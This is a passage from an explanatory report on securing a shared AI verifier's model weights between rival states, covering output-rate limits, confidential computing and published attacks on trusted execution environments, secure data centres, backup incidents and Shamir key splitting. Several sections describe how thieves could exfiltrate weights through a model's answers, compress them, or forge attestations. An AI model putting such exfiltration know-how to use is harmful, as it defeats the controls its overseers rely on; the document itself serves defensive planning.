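The weights must be delivered to each new site, and again to every site when the model is replaced. Parties who replace the verifier once a year would make ten deliveries over a decade with one site and thirty with three. RAND's rules forbid sending readable weights over public or unencrypted channels, and from SL3 upwards several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. A thief who intercepts an encrypted delivery can't use the weights without the key, but can keep the ciphertext and try to get the key later.

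For SL5, RAND suggested a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but has no function for outputting its weights. Staff would load the weights into the device inside the isolated network where they trained the model. Only the device would leave the network, so a courier would never carry the weights as an ordinary file. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

### Weights that leave through the verifier's answers

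A running copy has to send out at least a verdict. A thief who has taken over the server can hide pieces of the weights in its answers and put them together elsewhere. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats this as a contest between the thief and a defender who checks the server's work. The defender benefits because weights are very large and a model's normal work is predictable, but the huge number of calls that users of a commercial model expect to make each day helps the thief. A verifier would have far fewer users, and most of them would need only short answers.

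This makes limits on output rate unusually suitable for a verifier. At SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to limit all data leaving the protected area each year to a small fraction of the weights' size, such as 5%. For an 800-gigabyte verifier, that is 40 gigabytes a year, or about 110 megabytes a day. Sending out the whole file would take 20 years under this limit, compared with 11 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. A 1,000-word verdict is about six kilobytes, so the site could still send out about 18,000 verdicts a day.

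Thieves can shorten the wait by compressing the file. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with four bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. Four bits per weight would shrink the verifier to 200 gigabytes, which thieves could extract in five years, or a quarter of it in 15 months. A somewhat degraded copy might serve B well enough, since B could search it for blind spots and then try only the most promising ones on the real verifier.

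RAND therefore suggests setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. The allowance would fall to 4 gigabytes a year, still enough for about 1,800 verdicts a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also describes strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences. It suggests physically separating the machines that hold the weights from those that send the final output to users, so that the narrow connection carries only text the model generates.

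RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The objection about legitimate use is much weaker for a verifier than for a chatbot with millions of users. It would matter if inspectors needed to take out large files, such as detailed records of how the verifier reached its verdict, but they could read these inside the facility with some inconvenience.

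Extra copies weaken an output limit unless a single limit covers all of them. The copies are identical, so a thief with access to three sites can take a different third of the file from each, which cuts the time needed to steal the weights from 20 years to less than seven. Three sites sharing the 4-gigabyte allowance could still each return 600 verdicts a day. No output limit stops someone who steals a disk or opens the machine.

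### Confidential computing

Encrypting a stored file is easy, but a model has to calculate with readable numbers. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models require. Confidential computing instead lets the processor decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. For the verifier, the process could work as follows:

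1. C receives the weights as ciphertext. A separate key service, which C does not control, keeps the key.
2. C's processor creates a TEE and encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has.
3. As software loads into the TEE, the hardware records a fingerprint of it. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key of its own, and the signed record is called an attestation. The graphics processors that will run the model supply a similar record.
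4. The key service compares these records with the software that A and B approved. If everything matches, it sends the key into the TEE.
5. The TEE decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors over an encrypted link. The approved software lets only the verdict out.

Commercial hardware already supports these steps. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a system that fetches an encrypted model and releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation, so that the host can run the model without being able to read it. The company's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between graphics processors (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), which matters for a model too large for one chip.

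If the protection held, the parties could add running copies without adding people who can read the weights. B could even host a copy in its own territory. The approved software could count B's queries and stop answering at an agreed number, but it would also have to prevent B from resetting the count by restoring the machine to an earlier state.

Confidential computing does not guarantee access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider can normally still use its administrative controls to shut down or reconfigure a service, even if it cannot see inside. C can also cut the power. Whoever runs the key service can deny access too, by refusing to release the key after the next restart. An insecure backup of the weights elsewhere would make the arrangement pointless.

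### When the host is the thief

Most designs for confidential computing protect against other customers, hackers and dishonest administrators working through software. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of large AI models, trusts the processor makers' hardware and explicitly excludes attacks that tap the memory connections or swap the graphics processors. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but much less so for a state that suspects its host. B could buy identical machines, practise on them for months and then open the one that holds the verifier.

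Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that such an attacker can extract secrets. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, both place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The main weakness is that current processors produce the same ciphertext whenever the same data go to the same place under the same key, so an attacker can learn from the repetitions without breaking the encryption. TEE.fail watches the encrypted traffic for these repetitions, while Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

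A software update cannot remove this weakness, because the encryption is part of the processor. An older Intel technology for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, so a better design is possible. But the parties would have to wait for new chips and replace the old ones at every site.

The stolen secrets can include the keys that chips use to prove they are genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that attackers using TEE.fail can extract a complete certification key from Intel's system. A host with such a key might forge an attestation, and the key service would then send the verifier's key to an ordinary machine instead of a protected one. The paper's own attack needs no device in the machine. It uses flaws in the built-in security processor of one generation of AMD server processors to extract the secret from which the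 chip derives its attestation keys.

A forged attestation could put every copy of the verifier at risk. If the key service accepts any genuine chip of the right model, B can buy one in a shop, attack it, and use a forged attestation to request the key to an encrypted copy it intercepted on the way to C. The service should therefore accept only listed chips that inspectors from both sides have followed from the factory to the site. A host could still attack a listed chip after it is installed.

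*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because an attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. This helps if the guards work for the party that wants to protect the weights, but at a site in B's territory they may work for B. Confidential computing there would need permanent inspectors, or a sealed enclosure that shows if it has been opened. Some proposed enclosures would permanently disable the chip if they detected tampering, which would protect the weights but also give the host an easy way to disable the verifier.

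RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) rules require a trusted execution environment (TEE) that withstands physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that existing TEEs for graphics processors did not. The parties can still use confidential computing, which relies on TEEs, to keep out hackers and ordinary staff, but they should not rely on it to keep a copy secret in a rival's building.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

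The building and its contents can also protect against physical attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for facilities that would run trained models at SL5. The strategy strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It applies formal methods to the most sensitive components and to the rules for communication between separate parts. These methods use mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification. Designers also leave out every feature the facility does not need, so that an attacker has less to exploit.

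This is a considerable change from 2024, when RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. In 2025 Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a model could keep answering queries at SL5. RAND now thinks proven technologies would be enough to build such a facility, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

This design, too, limits access. The facility has limited connections to the outside, its software is fixed and few people may enter. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out many ordinary uses, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) makes similar choices for protecting an AI data centre against a hostile state. Its design has no networking, restricts what people can bring in and keeps as few staff on site as possible. It also allows service to be delayed and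 intermittent.

A verifier could still work under most of these restrictions. Many compliance checks can wait a day, and A and B would want fixed software anyway, so that neither could secretly change it. But a thorough inspection may need test programs that nobody wrote in advance. Each new program would have to pass a security review before it entered the facility, and B could delay an unwelcome test by objecting to its code. The parties could approve a flexible set of testing tools in advance, although that would make the system larger and harder to check.

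A facility of this kind would also change the best number of copies. Suppose it raises the chance that a copy is out of action from 5% to 20%, but cuts the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.1%. With these invented figures, a second copy is worth keeping if a theft would be less than about 160 times as bad as an outage, and a third if it would be less than 32 times as bad. At the less secure sites, the limits were 4.8 and 0.24. Strong security with poor access therefore favours more sites, provided that each is equally well protected and the parties can afford them. The parties could also schedule maintenance so that it never closes two sites at the same time.

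The theft figure is realistic only if the operator wants to keep the weights secret. A host that builds the facility itself can leave a hidden connection in a wall or replace a data diode with something that looks like one. A and B would therefore need inspectors on site from the first day of construction, and each would need to be able to test randomly chosen components before they were installed.

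## Backup and disaster recovery for model weights

Organisations have standard methods for restoring computer systems after fires, breakdowns and staff mistakes. Most would also work for a verifier, and some would work better than usual because its weights seldom change. But these methods were designed for data whose owners worry more about loss than theft, and a few would make the weights much easier to steal.

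### The 3-2-1 rule

The best-known rule of thumb for backups is to keep three copies of the data, including the one in use, on two kinds of storage, with one copy away from the main site. A second kind of storage protects against a fault that affects only the first, such as a bad batch of disks, and the distant copy survives a fire or flood at the main site. Many organisations also keep a copy offline, on a tape or drive that they connect only when they need it, so that an attacker who takes over the network can't delete it.

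C could follow the 3-2-1 rule by running one copy of the verifier, keeping a second on tape in the same building and storing a third in a vault abroad. Keeping the tape offline does little to stop a guard from stealing it. Three unencrypted copies would rarely be worth the added risk of theft, so the tape and the copy abroad should both be encrypted.

The location of the last copy can matter more than the number of copies. Cidon (2015) found in *Data Durability in Cloud Storage Systems* that two copies in one cluster of machines are enough to cope with independent failures, but even three are too few when a power cut stops many machines at once. He proposed moving the third copy to separate equipment or a remote site, which barely slows the system because it seldom reads that copy. His full scheme also chooses more carefully which machines hold the same data. Compared with random placement,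 it made the average time before a cluster lost data 100,000 times longer, with no extra storage. That factor applies to systems that scatter pieces of data over thousands of machines, so the gain for a few whole copies of a verifier would be different.

Storing a copy far away doesn't by itself make it independent. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 615,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems in May 2024 when Google's cloud service deleted them. PC Gamer's *Always keep backups* reported that the deletion took the fund's entire account and all its backups, and that services were down for nearly two weeks. Google Cloud's own review, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), describes a narrower deletion. According to the review, staff left one field blank in an internal tool when they set up one of the fund's private clouds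 in early 2023. The tool filled in a one-year term, and the system deleted that private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because Google sends one only when the customer has requested the deletion.

UniSuper had spread its systems over two locations as a precaution, but Data Center Dynamics' *Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud subscription* reported that the deletion removed the systems in both. The fund recovered with the help of backups the deletion did not reach. Google says some of these were in a separate Google storage service, and Data Center Dynamics mentions others with a different provider.

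Keeping verifier sites in three countries would not protect them from deletion if one contractor's management software could erase them all. A provider can also cut off a customer without deleting anything. The Pragmatic Engineer reports, in a note added to *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), that Google Cloud took the infrastructure company Railway offline in May 2026 by blocking its account. At least one copy of the verifier therefore needs different administrators from the others, and no account shared with them that could be used to delete or lock it.

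### Recovery objectives

How elaborate a backup has to be depends on how long its owner can wait and how much recent data it can afford to lose. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use three measures:

- The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption of an activity that its owner is willing to accept.
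- The recovery time objective is the longest that a particular system may stay down before the effects become unacceptable. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because work remains to be done after the system comes back.
- The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the owner must be able to restore the data.

If the agreement entitles A to a verdict within 72 hours of asking for one, and an inspection takes 24 hours, the verifier's recovery time objective can be no more than 48 hours. By comparison, NIST says US federal agencies must be able to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them at another site for up to 30 days.

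The recovery point is much easier. A bank that backs up its accounts at midnight and loses its machines at noon loses half a day of transactions. The verifier's weights don't change between updates, so a copy made on the day A and B approved them stays exact until the next update. The parties therefore don't need nightly backups of the weights or a permanent connection between sites, which a thief could use. The query logs, the evidence and the record of past verdicts change every day and need frequent backups, but these files are small, and the parties can store them apart from the weights.

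An update makes every backup out of date at once. If C's site burns down the week after an update and the only other copy is last year's version, the parties have to choose between having no verifier and using one whose weaknesses B has had longer to study. They should deliver the new version to the backup sites before C starts to use it.

NIST advises organisations to find the point where the cost of downtime balances the cost of recovering quickly, since faster recovery needs more expensive equipment. For the verifier, faster recovery also tends to require keeping the weights, keys and chips closer together, which makes theft easier. If the parties could tolerate two days without the verifier, a one-hour recovery target would not be worth the added expense and risk of theft.

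### Hot, warm and cold sites

An organisation that loses its main site needs somewhere else to work. The first three columns of this table follow NIST's categories, and the last applies them to the verifier.

| Standby site | What is there beforehand | Setup time | What the verifier's parties might keep there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Space, power and cooling | Long | Nothing secret |
| Warm | Some or all of the equipment | Medium | Inspected chips and a ciphertext copy, with the key elsewhere |
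| Hot | All of the equipment, and staff | Short | The same, with the key at hand |
| Mirrored | A duplicate of the main site, kept identical in real time | Almost none | A second running copy |

A warm site probably suits a verifier best. Once the key arrives, staff can decrypt the weights and load them from local drives. At five gigabytes per second, a two-terabyte file takes less than seven minutes to read. Most of the recovery time is spent bringing the key and the people authorized to use it to the site, which can comfortably be done within two days.

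A cold site would work only if the parties could get chips quickly. NIST suggests either agreements with suppliers for priority delivery or a stock of spare equipment bought in advance. It cautions that in a large disaster, suppliers will often first serve customers whose work affects health and safety. The verifier's parties should also trust only chips that inspectors have followed from the factory, and they can't order those in an emergency. A verifier with a trillion weights would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the parties would have to buy, inspect and seal them long before any failure.

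Sharing a standby site saves money, but NIST points out that a commercial site may have promised the same space to several customers, who could all need it after the same disaster. Two organisations can instead agree to host each other's systems, though NIST advises them to check what sensitive data the partner's privileged users could reach. If A and B did this, each would have the other's staff working near systems that hold the weights.

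A fire in South Korea showed why an organisation needs standby machines as well as copies of its data. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at a government data centre in Daejeon. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems there (4.3%) had standby servers. None of the 96 destroyed systems had any. The agency that runs the centre said it backed up the data of more than 60% of its major systems every day, but it couldn't use those copies until someone found, cleaned or replaced the servers.

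Six days after the fire, 110 systems were working again. According to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*, the count of stopped systems later rose to 709, and the government restored the last of them on 29 December. It announced full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire.

G-Drive, a file store used by about 125,000 officials, had no backup and permanently lost 858 terabytes of data when it was destroyed. In Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, an official said that G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". A two-terabyte verifier is over 400 times smaller, so its size would not justify keeping only one copy. Fear of theft is a better reason, but the parties would then be accepting that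 one fire could end verification.

The South Korean government has since regraded about 15,000 systems by their effect on the public. *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reports that systems in the first grade must recover within one hour, those in the second within 3 to 12 hours, those in the third within one to five days and those in the fourth within three weeks. The first grade also requires a second system with the same functions in a separate data centre. A verifier that the parties use only for routine checks could probably go in the third grade. They would need the first grade, and therefore two running copies, only if they expected to consult the verifier during a crisis.

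The government plans to copy the data from 121 important systems at Daejeon to another centre by mid-2027 and to finish adding the servers in 2028. That order is sensible for public records, because a surviving copy has value even if nobody can use it yet. The verifier's parties should instead send the weights only when the chips are in place, because until then the extra copy would add a risk of theft without being able to produce a verdict.

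### Fast restoration and fast theft

If a standby site has no copy of the weights, someone has to send it one. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the link. The last column of the table gives the transfer time for a version compressed to four bits per weight, which might be good enough for a thief.

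| Link speed | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed file (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

No single link speed is both fast enough for restoration and slow enough to prevent theft. To restore the verifier within 48 hours, the parties need at least 93 megabits per second, even if everything else takes no time. At that speed, a thief could take the compressed version in 12 hours. The parties can't restore from the compressed version, because A and B approved the exact file and its verdicts might differ. A thief also has no deadline and could spread the transfer over months.

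NIST's draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), discusses both access to data and the risk of theft but doesn't say how to reconcile them. Guo and Tomlinson describe special machines that move data quickly between a centre's internal storage and the outside, and add that some high-security centres can limit the speed of traffic in and out. They count model theft by insiders among the main threats, partly because data can leave so fast. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and staff to other work. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres have no established security standards yet.

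One solution is to give the storage site a fast cable that stays physically unplugged until the parties declare an emergency, while the running site sends verdicts over a low-bandwidth one. This works if inspectors can see that the fast cable is unplugged. If the link is switched on and off in software, whoever controls the software can open it without inspectors noticing.

Physical delivery avoids the cable. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte drive in 24 hours matches a link of 185 megabits per second. The drive moves only when people hand it over, so each side can send an escort and sign for it. The weights should be encrypted, and the key should travel by another route. The main weakness is that B may control the roads or the airspace, or may delay a visa for A's escort, and delays are most likely during a dispute.

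For that reason, it is usually better to place a ciphertext copy at the standby site in advance, so that only the key has to be sent in an emergency. Sending a 256-bit key over even the one-megabit link takes about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with 185 days for the weights. But the key's small size also makes it easier to steal, and a limit on output speed that would delay theft of the weights for years does not protect the key. Once thieves have the ciphertext, the security of the weights depends on how well the custodians protect the key.

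### The theft of LastPass's backup

LastPass, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, had followed much of the standard advice by running its service from its own data centres and keeping an encrypted backup in Amazon's cloud for disaster recovery. Thieves copied that backup between 19 August and 22 September 2022. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains how they did it in *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

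To read LastPass's backup, the thieves needed an access key for Amazon's storage and a separate encryption key. LastPass stored an encrypted copy of the encryption key in its source code, which the thieves took after breaking into a developer's laptop. The key needed to decrypt it was in the password vaults of four senior employees. One of them opened the vault on a home computer that also ran entertainment software with a known security flaw. The thieves used the flaw to record the employee's master password and found the remaining keys in the vault. LastPass had noticed the first break-in and replaced its access keys by 18 August, but the thieves were in the same employee's vault again the next day.

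Only four people could unlock the key, well below the 20 whom RAND would allow to copy weights at SL3. But each of them could unlock it alone, so a thief needed to compromise only one home computer. Letting one person unlock the key makes recovery easier in an emergency, but it also makes theft easier.

LastPass's security team also took 18 days to hear of the warning. On 15 October, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity, and staff forwarded it to a mailing list made up almost entirely of people from a sister company. Nobody was sure who should deal with it. A verifier with custodians in three countries would be prone to the same confusion unless the custodians agreed in advance who investigates an alert at a backup site.

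The stolen data included account details of 1,631,410 customers in the United Kingdom, and the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283. The passwords inside the vaults had a second layer of encryption based on each customer's master password, and the ICO saw no evidence that the thieves had read them. In *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, the cryptocurrency analysis company TRM Labs reports new waves of thefts from customers' digital wallets throughout 2024 and 2025, and explains that anyone holding the stolen vaults can keep guessing weak master passwords on their own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach* reports that about 30 million vaults were exposed and that TRM traced $35 million in cryptocurrency.

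Both accounts can be right, since the ICO reported only what its own investigation found, while TRM inferred the cause of the thefts from the movement of money. If TRM is right, the original theft was still causing losses three years later.

Thieves can't guess a randomly chosen 256-bit key, so an encrypted copy of the verifier's weights would be safer than a vault protected by a weak password, unless someone leaked or sold the key. If an encrypted copy were stolen, changing the key would protect only the copies the custodians still had, because the old key would still open the stolen one. The parties would then have to guard the old key for as long as the verifier remained in use, or replace the verifier.

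### Testing a backup without exposing it

Backups often turn out to be unreadable when someone needs them. NIST therefore recommends testing regularly that staff can retrieve the files without errors and that the standby site is suitably configured. Its sample policy calls for testing the recovery plan and the staff every year.

The most convincing test of a backup is to restore the real system from it. With three backup sites, each fully tested once a year, the custodians would decrypt the verifier 30 times in a decade just for testing. Each test would put readable weights on machines that staff don't normally run, and a dishonest employee would know the date in advance.

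The parties can check most of the process without the real weights:

1. Inspectors read the whole ciphertext file and compare its fingerprint with the one recorded on delivery. This shows that the file is intact and needs no key.
2. The key's custodians use it to decrypt a short test message on an isolated machine, which shows that they have the right key and can reach it in time.
3. Staff load a harmless model of the same size and design on the standby chips and run it, which tests the hardware and the procedure.

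These checks would miss a fault that appears only when the real file and the real key are used together, so a full test still makes sense after each update, with inspectors from both sides present. It should include sample cases with the verifier's correct output already on record. Guo and Tomlinson warn that defective chips can make calculation errors without any sign of a fault, and there has been little chance to notice a defect in chips that have been in storage for years.

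### Habits that endanger a secret

Many organisations keep months or years of old backups so that they can restore a version from before a fault or an attack. If the parties replaced the verifier every year and deleted nothing, three sites would hold 30 files after ten years. Old versions may share blind spots with the current one, and guards tend to take less care of material that looks obsolete. The parties could keep the previous version for a few weeks in case the new one fails, and then destroy it. If each version has its own key, destroying every copy of a version's key makes all its encrypted copies useless, including any on forgotten tapes.

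The parties would also have to switch off automatic backups, which are normally good practice. Ordinary backup software copies whatever it finds, and a snapshot of a running machine's memory could include the decrypted weights, so C's data centre should leave the verifier's machines out of its general backups. Training systems also save regular checkpoints automatically, which Guo and Tomlinson recommend so that a long training run can continue after a hardware failure. A finished verifier can restart from its approved file, so the parties can destroy its checkpoints once training ends.

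The recovery plan would help a thief because, to be useful in an emergency, it has to state where the copies are, who can release the keys and how to reach those people. NIST tells organisations to control who receives the plan. The parties sharing the verifier could go further and give each site only the instructions for its own part, but they would then need to rehearse together to check that the parts fit.

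Organisations also like to keep a spare key somewhere accessible, which RAND's SL5 rules forbid. If all copies of the verifier used the same key, a spare in one official's safe would keep the copies usable if the main key were lost. But it would also give that official, or anyone who could coerce or bribe them, the means to read every copy.

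## Encrypting copies and splitting them among custodians

Custodians can split the key into shares so that several of them must act together to use it. This avoids relying on a single key, or on a spare that one official could misuse. The method dates from 1979, takes very little computing and already protects one of the internet's most important keys. But it protects the weights only in storage, and it works less well against a custodian than against an outsider.

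### What encryption changes

Once the parties encrypt the weights, keeping extra copies adds little risk that the weights will leak. Three sites can each store the encrypted file, and a thief who takes all three copies still needs the key. If each site has a 5% chance of being out of action, the chance that none can supply the file is 0.0125%, the same as with three unencrypted copies.

The trade-off then applies to the key. If only C holds it, and the key is as likely to be unavailable or stolen as C's unencrypted copy was, the parties again face a 5% chance of an outage and a 1% yearly chance of theft. If A, B and C each hold the whole key, the chances are the same as with three unencrypted copies, and each of them can read the weights in private.

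Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, described the same dilemma for encryption keys and noted that encrypting the key with a second key doesn't solve it, because someone then has to guard the second key.

The key is still much easier to manage than the weights. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. Custodians can easily split it or keep it on a smartcard, they need no AI chips to look after it, and they seldom have to use it.

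### Shamir's threshold scheme

Shamir begins with a textbook exercise. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To split a secret D into n shares, a person or machine called the dealer picks random coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and forms

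q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than both D and n, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The dealer gives q(1) to the first custodian, q(2) to the second, and so on, but gives nobody q(0), which is the secret.

For a 2-of-3 scheme, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 12, the prime is 17 and the random coefficient is 7, then q(x) = 12 + 7x (mod 17).

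- A receives q(1) = 19, which leaves 2.
- B receives q(2) = 26, which leaves 9.
- C receives q(3) = 33, which leaves 16.

If A and B pool their shares, they find that the line rises by 7 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its value at x = 0 is 2 − 7 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. A and C, or B and C, get the same answer.

A's share shows only that the line passes through 2 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the coefficient would be 2, and if the secret were 1, the coefficient would be 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one coefficient, and the dealer chose the coefficient at random, so A's share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power A has. The same method can split a 256-bit key using a much larger prime, and each share is about as long as the key.

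The dealer has the whole key at least briefly, so A and B would want a device that both have inspected to create the key, split it and erase it.

Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. If everyone must agree, any one member can stop the group from acting. In a k-of-n scheme, any k members can act and any n − k + 1 can block, so a 2-of-3 scheme takes two custodians to act and two to block. Members can also hold different numbers of shares. If A and B held one share each, C held two and the threshold were three, C could open the verifier with either A or B, but A and B could not open it without C.

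### Splitting the key instead of the weights

The custodians could apply Shamir's scheme to the weights themselves, one block at a time. But each share would be as large as the original file, so a 2-of-3 split of a two-terabyte verifier would take up six terabytes. In 1993 Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, described a more economical method:

1. The dealer encrypts the file with a random key.
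2. The dealer cuts the ciphertext into n fragments, with enough redundancy that any k of them can rebuild it. Each fragment is 1/k the size of the file.
3. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme.
4. Each custodian receives one fragment and one share of the key.

In Krawczyk's example, five servers hold a confidential database that any three can recover. Each server stores a share one third the size of the database, so the five shares take up 66% more space than the database alone. Splitting the whole database with Shamir's scheme would add 400%.

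For a verifier, it would probably be better to skip the second step and keep the whole ciphertext at every site. Storage is cheap compared with AI chips. A standby site with only its own one-terabyte fragment would have to fetch another terabyte from abroad before it could start, which takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. The one advantage of fragments is that a thief who later obtained the key would need to rob two sites to get the full weights.

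Krawczyk's method is only as secure as the cipher it uses, whereas Shamir's scheme withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power. Krawczyk doesn't consider this a practical limitation, because most systems that use perfect secret sharing already depend on a cipher for something else, such as delivering the shares.

Both basic methods assume that custodians return correct shares. If B hands in 10 instead of 9 in the worked example, the line appears to rise by 8, and A calculates the key as 2 − 8 = −6, or 11. If B can see this wrong answer, it can correct for its lie and recover 12, so B learns the key and A doesn't. Krawczyk's remedies include digital signatures that expose altered shares. The key can then be recovered as long as enough honest custodians remain to reach the threshold, so with 2-of-3 shares A and C can recover it without B.

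### The chances of an outage and a theft with split keys

Let u now be the chance that a given share is unavailable when the custodians need the key, and p the yearly chance that somebody steals a given share. An outage happens when at least n − k + 1 shares are missing, and a theft succeeds when the thief gets at least k:

P(outage) = Σ (n choose j) × u^j × (1 − u)^(n−j), for j from n − k + 1 to n

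P(theft) = Σ (n choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), for j from k to n

The term (n choose j) is the number of ways to pick j shares out of n. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the formulas reduce to 3u²(1 − u) + u³ and 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, u = 5% and p = 1%. It assumes the worst case for theft, in which every thief already has the ciphertext.

| Arrangement | Outage when needed | Theft in a year |
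|---|---|---|
| One plain copy | 5% | 1% |
| Three plain copies | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| 2-of-3 shares | 0.725% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-3 shares | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 0.116% | 0.001% |

With 2-of-3 shares, an outage is about seven times less likely than with one plain copy, and a theft about 34 times less likely. Each extra plain copy makes an outage less likely but a theft more likely, whereas splitting can reduce both risks. Three plain copies still give the best access, but their theft risk is a hundred times that of 2-of-3 shares, which few parties would accept.

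These figures depend on the shares failing independently. If a tenth of the thefts came from a flaw that exposed every custodian's share at once, the yearly risk with 2-of-3 shares would rise fourfold, to about 0.12%. The outage figures cover only the key. The custodians still need a site with working chips, and if they have only one, its 5% chance of an outage will make up most of the total outage risk.

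Computer scientists studied the same trade-off for ordinary data around 2001, in a project called PASIS at Carnegie Mellon University. *Survivable storage systems* (Ganger, Khosla and colleagues, 2001) describes how PASIS used threshold schemes to spread trust across servers, so that users didn't have to rely on any one of them. Each server also kept old versions of the data and a full record of who had used them, to protect against dishonest users. A companion paper, *Selecting the right data distribution scheme for a survivable storage system* (2001), compares choices of encoding, k and n on performance, availability and security, and concludes that no choice is right for all systems. The choice is easier for a verifier in one respect, because its operators load the weights rarely and can sacrifice speed for availability and security.

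The 3-of-3 scheme appeals to rivals because each has a veto, but it fails if any one of them loses their part of the key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, used this scheme for its annual election in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the encrypted ballots. One trustee permanently lost their part, so nobody could learn the result. The association had to repeat the election, and it changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees would be enough. That loss, among some of the world's leading experts, is a reason to doubt a very low u for human custodians. The association could hold another vote, but encrypted weights cannot be recovered without the key unless another copy exists.

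### When the thief or the obstructor holds a share

The formulas assume that thieves are outsiders, but B is both a likely thief of a verifier's weights and a likely custodian. As a custodian, B already holds one share and can refuse to hand it over when A asks for a check. The next table gives A's chance of an outage if B never cooperates, and B's chance of getting the weights if it tries to steal from the other custodians. In the 3-of-5 scheme, the custodians are A, B and three other states.

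| Arrangement | Outage for A if B refuses to help | B obtains the weights within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One plain copy at C | 5% | 1% |
| Plain copies at A, B and C | 0.25% | Certain |
| 2-of-3 shares | 9.75% | 1.99% |
| 3-of-3 shares | Certain | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 shares | 1.40% | 0.059% |

If custodian B is hostile, 2-of-3 shares do worse than a single plain copy at C on both access and theft. A needs its own share and C's to be available, while B, which already holds one share, needs to steal only one of those two. The comparison is a little unfair to splitting, because a share in a safe is probably harder to steal than a file on a working server, and A has every reason to guard its own share well. Even so, splitting loses its large advantage over a single copy.

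A 3-of-5 scheme restores most of the benefit of splitting. B has to steal two more shares, and A can do without B if three of the four custodians other than B respond. Two rivals and one neutral state are too few custodians for a threshold scheme to work well, unless the rivals trust the neutral state a great deal. The 3-of-5 figures assume that the three other states are independent of B. If B can count on one of them as an ally, it needs to steal only one share.

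### The internet's root signing key

The best-documented working example of split custody is in the domain name system, which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Computers use digital signatures to detect forged entries, and trust in those signatures starts from one key, the root key signing key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the non-profit ICANN, publishes the rules for guarding that key.

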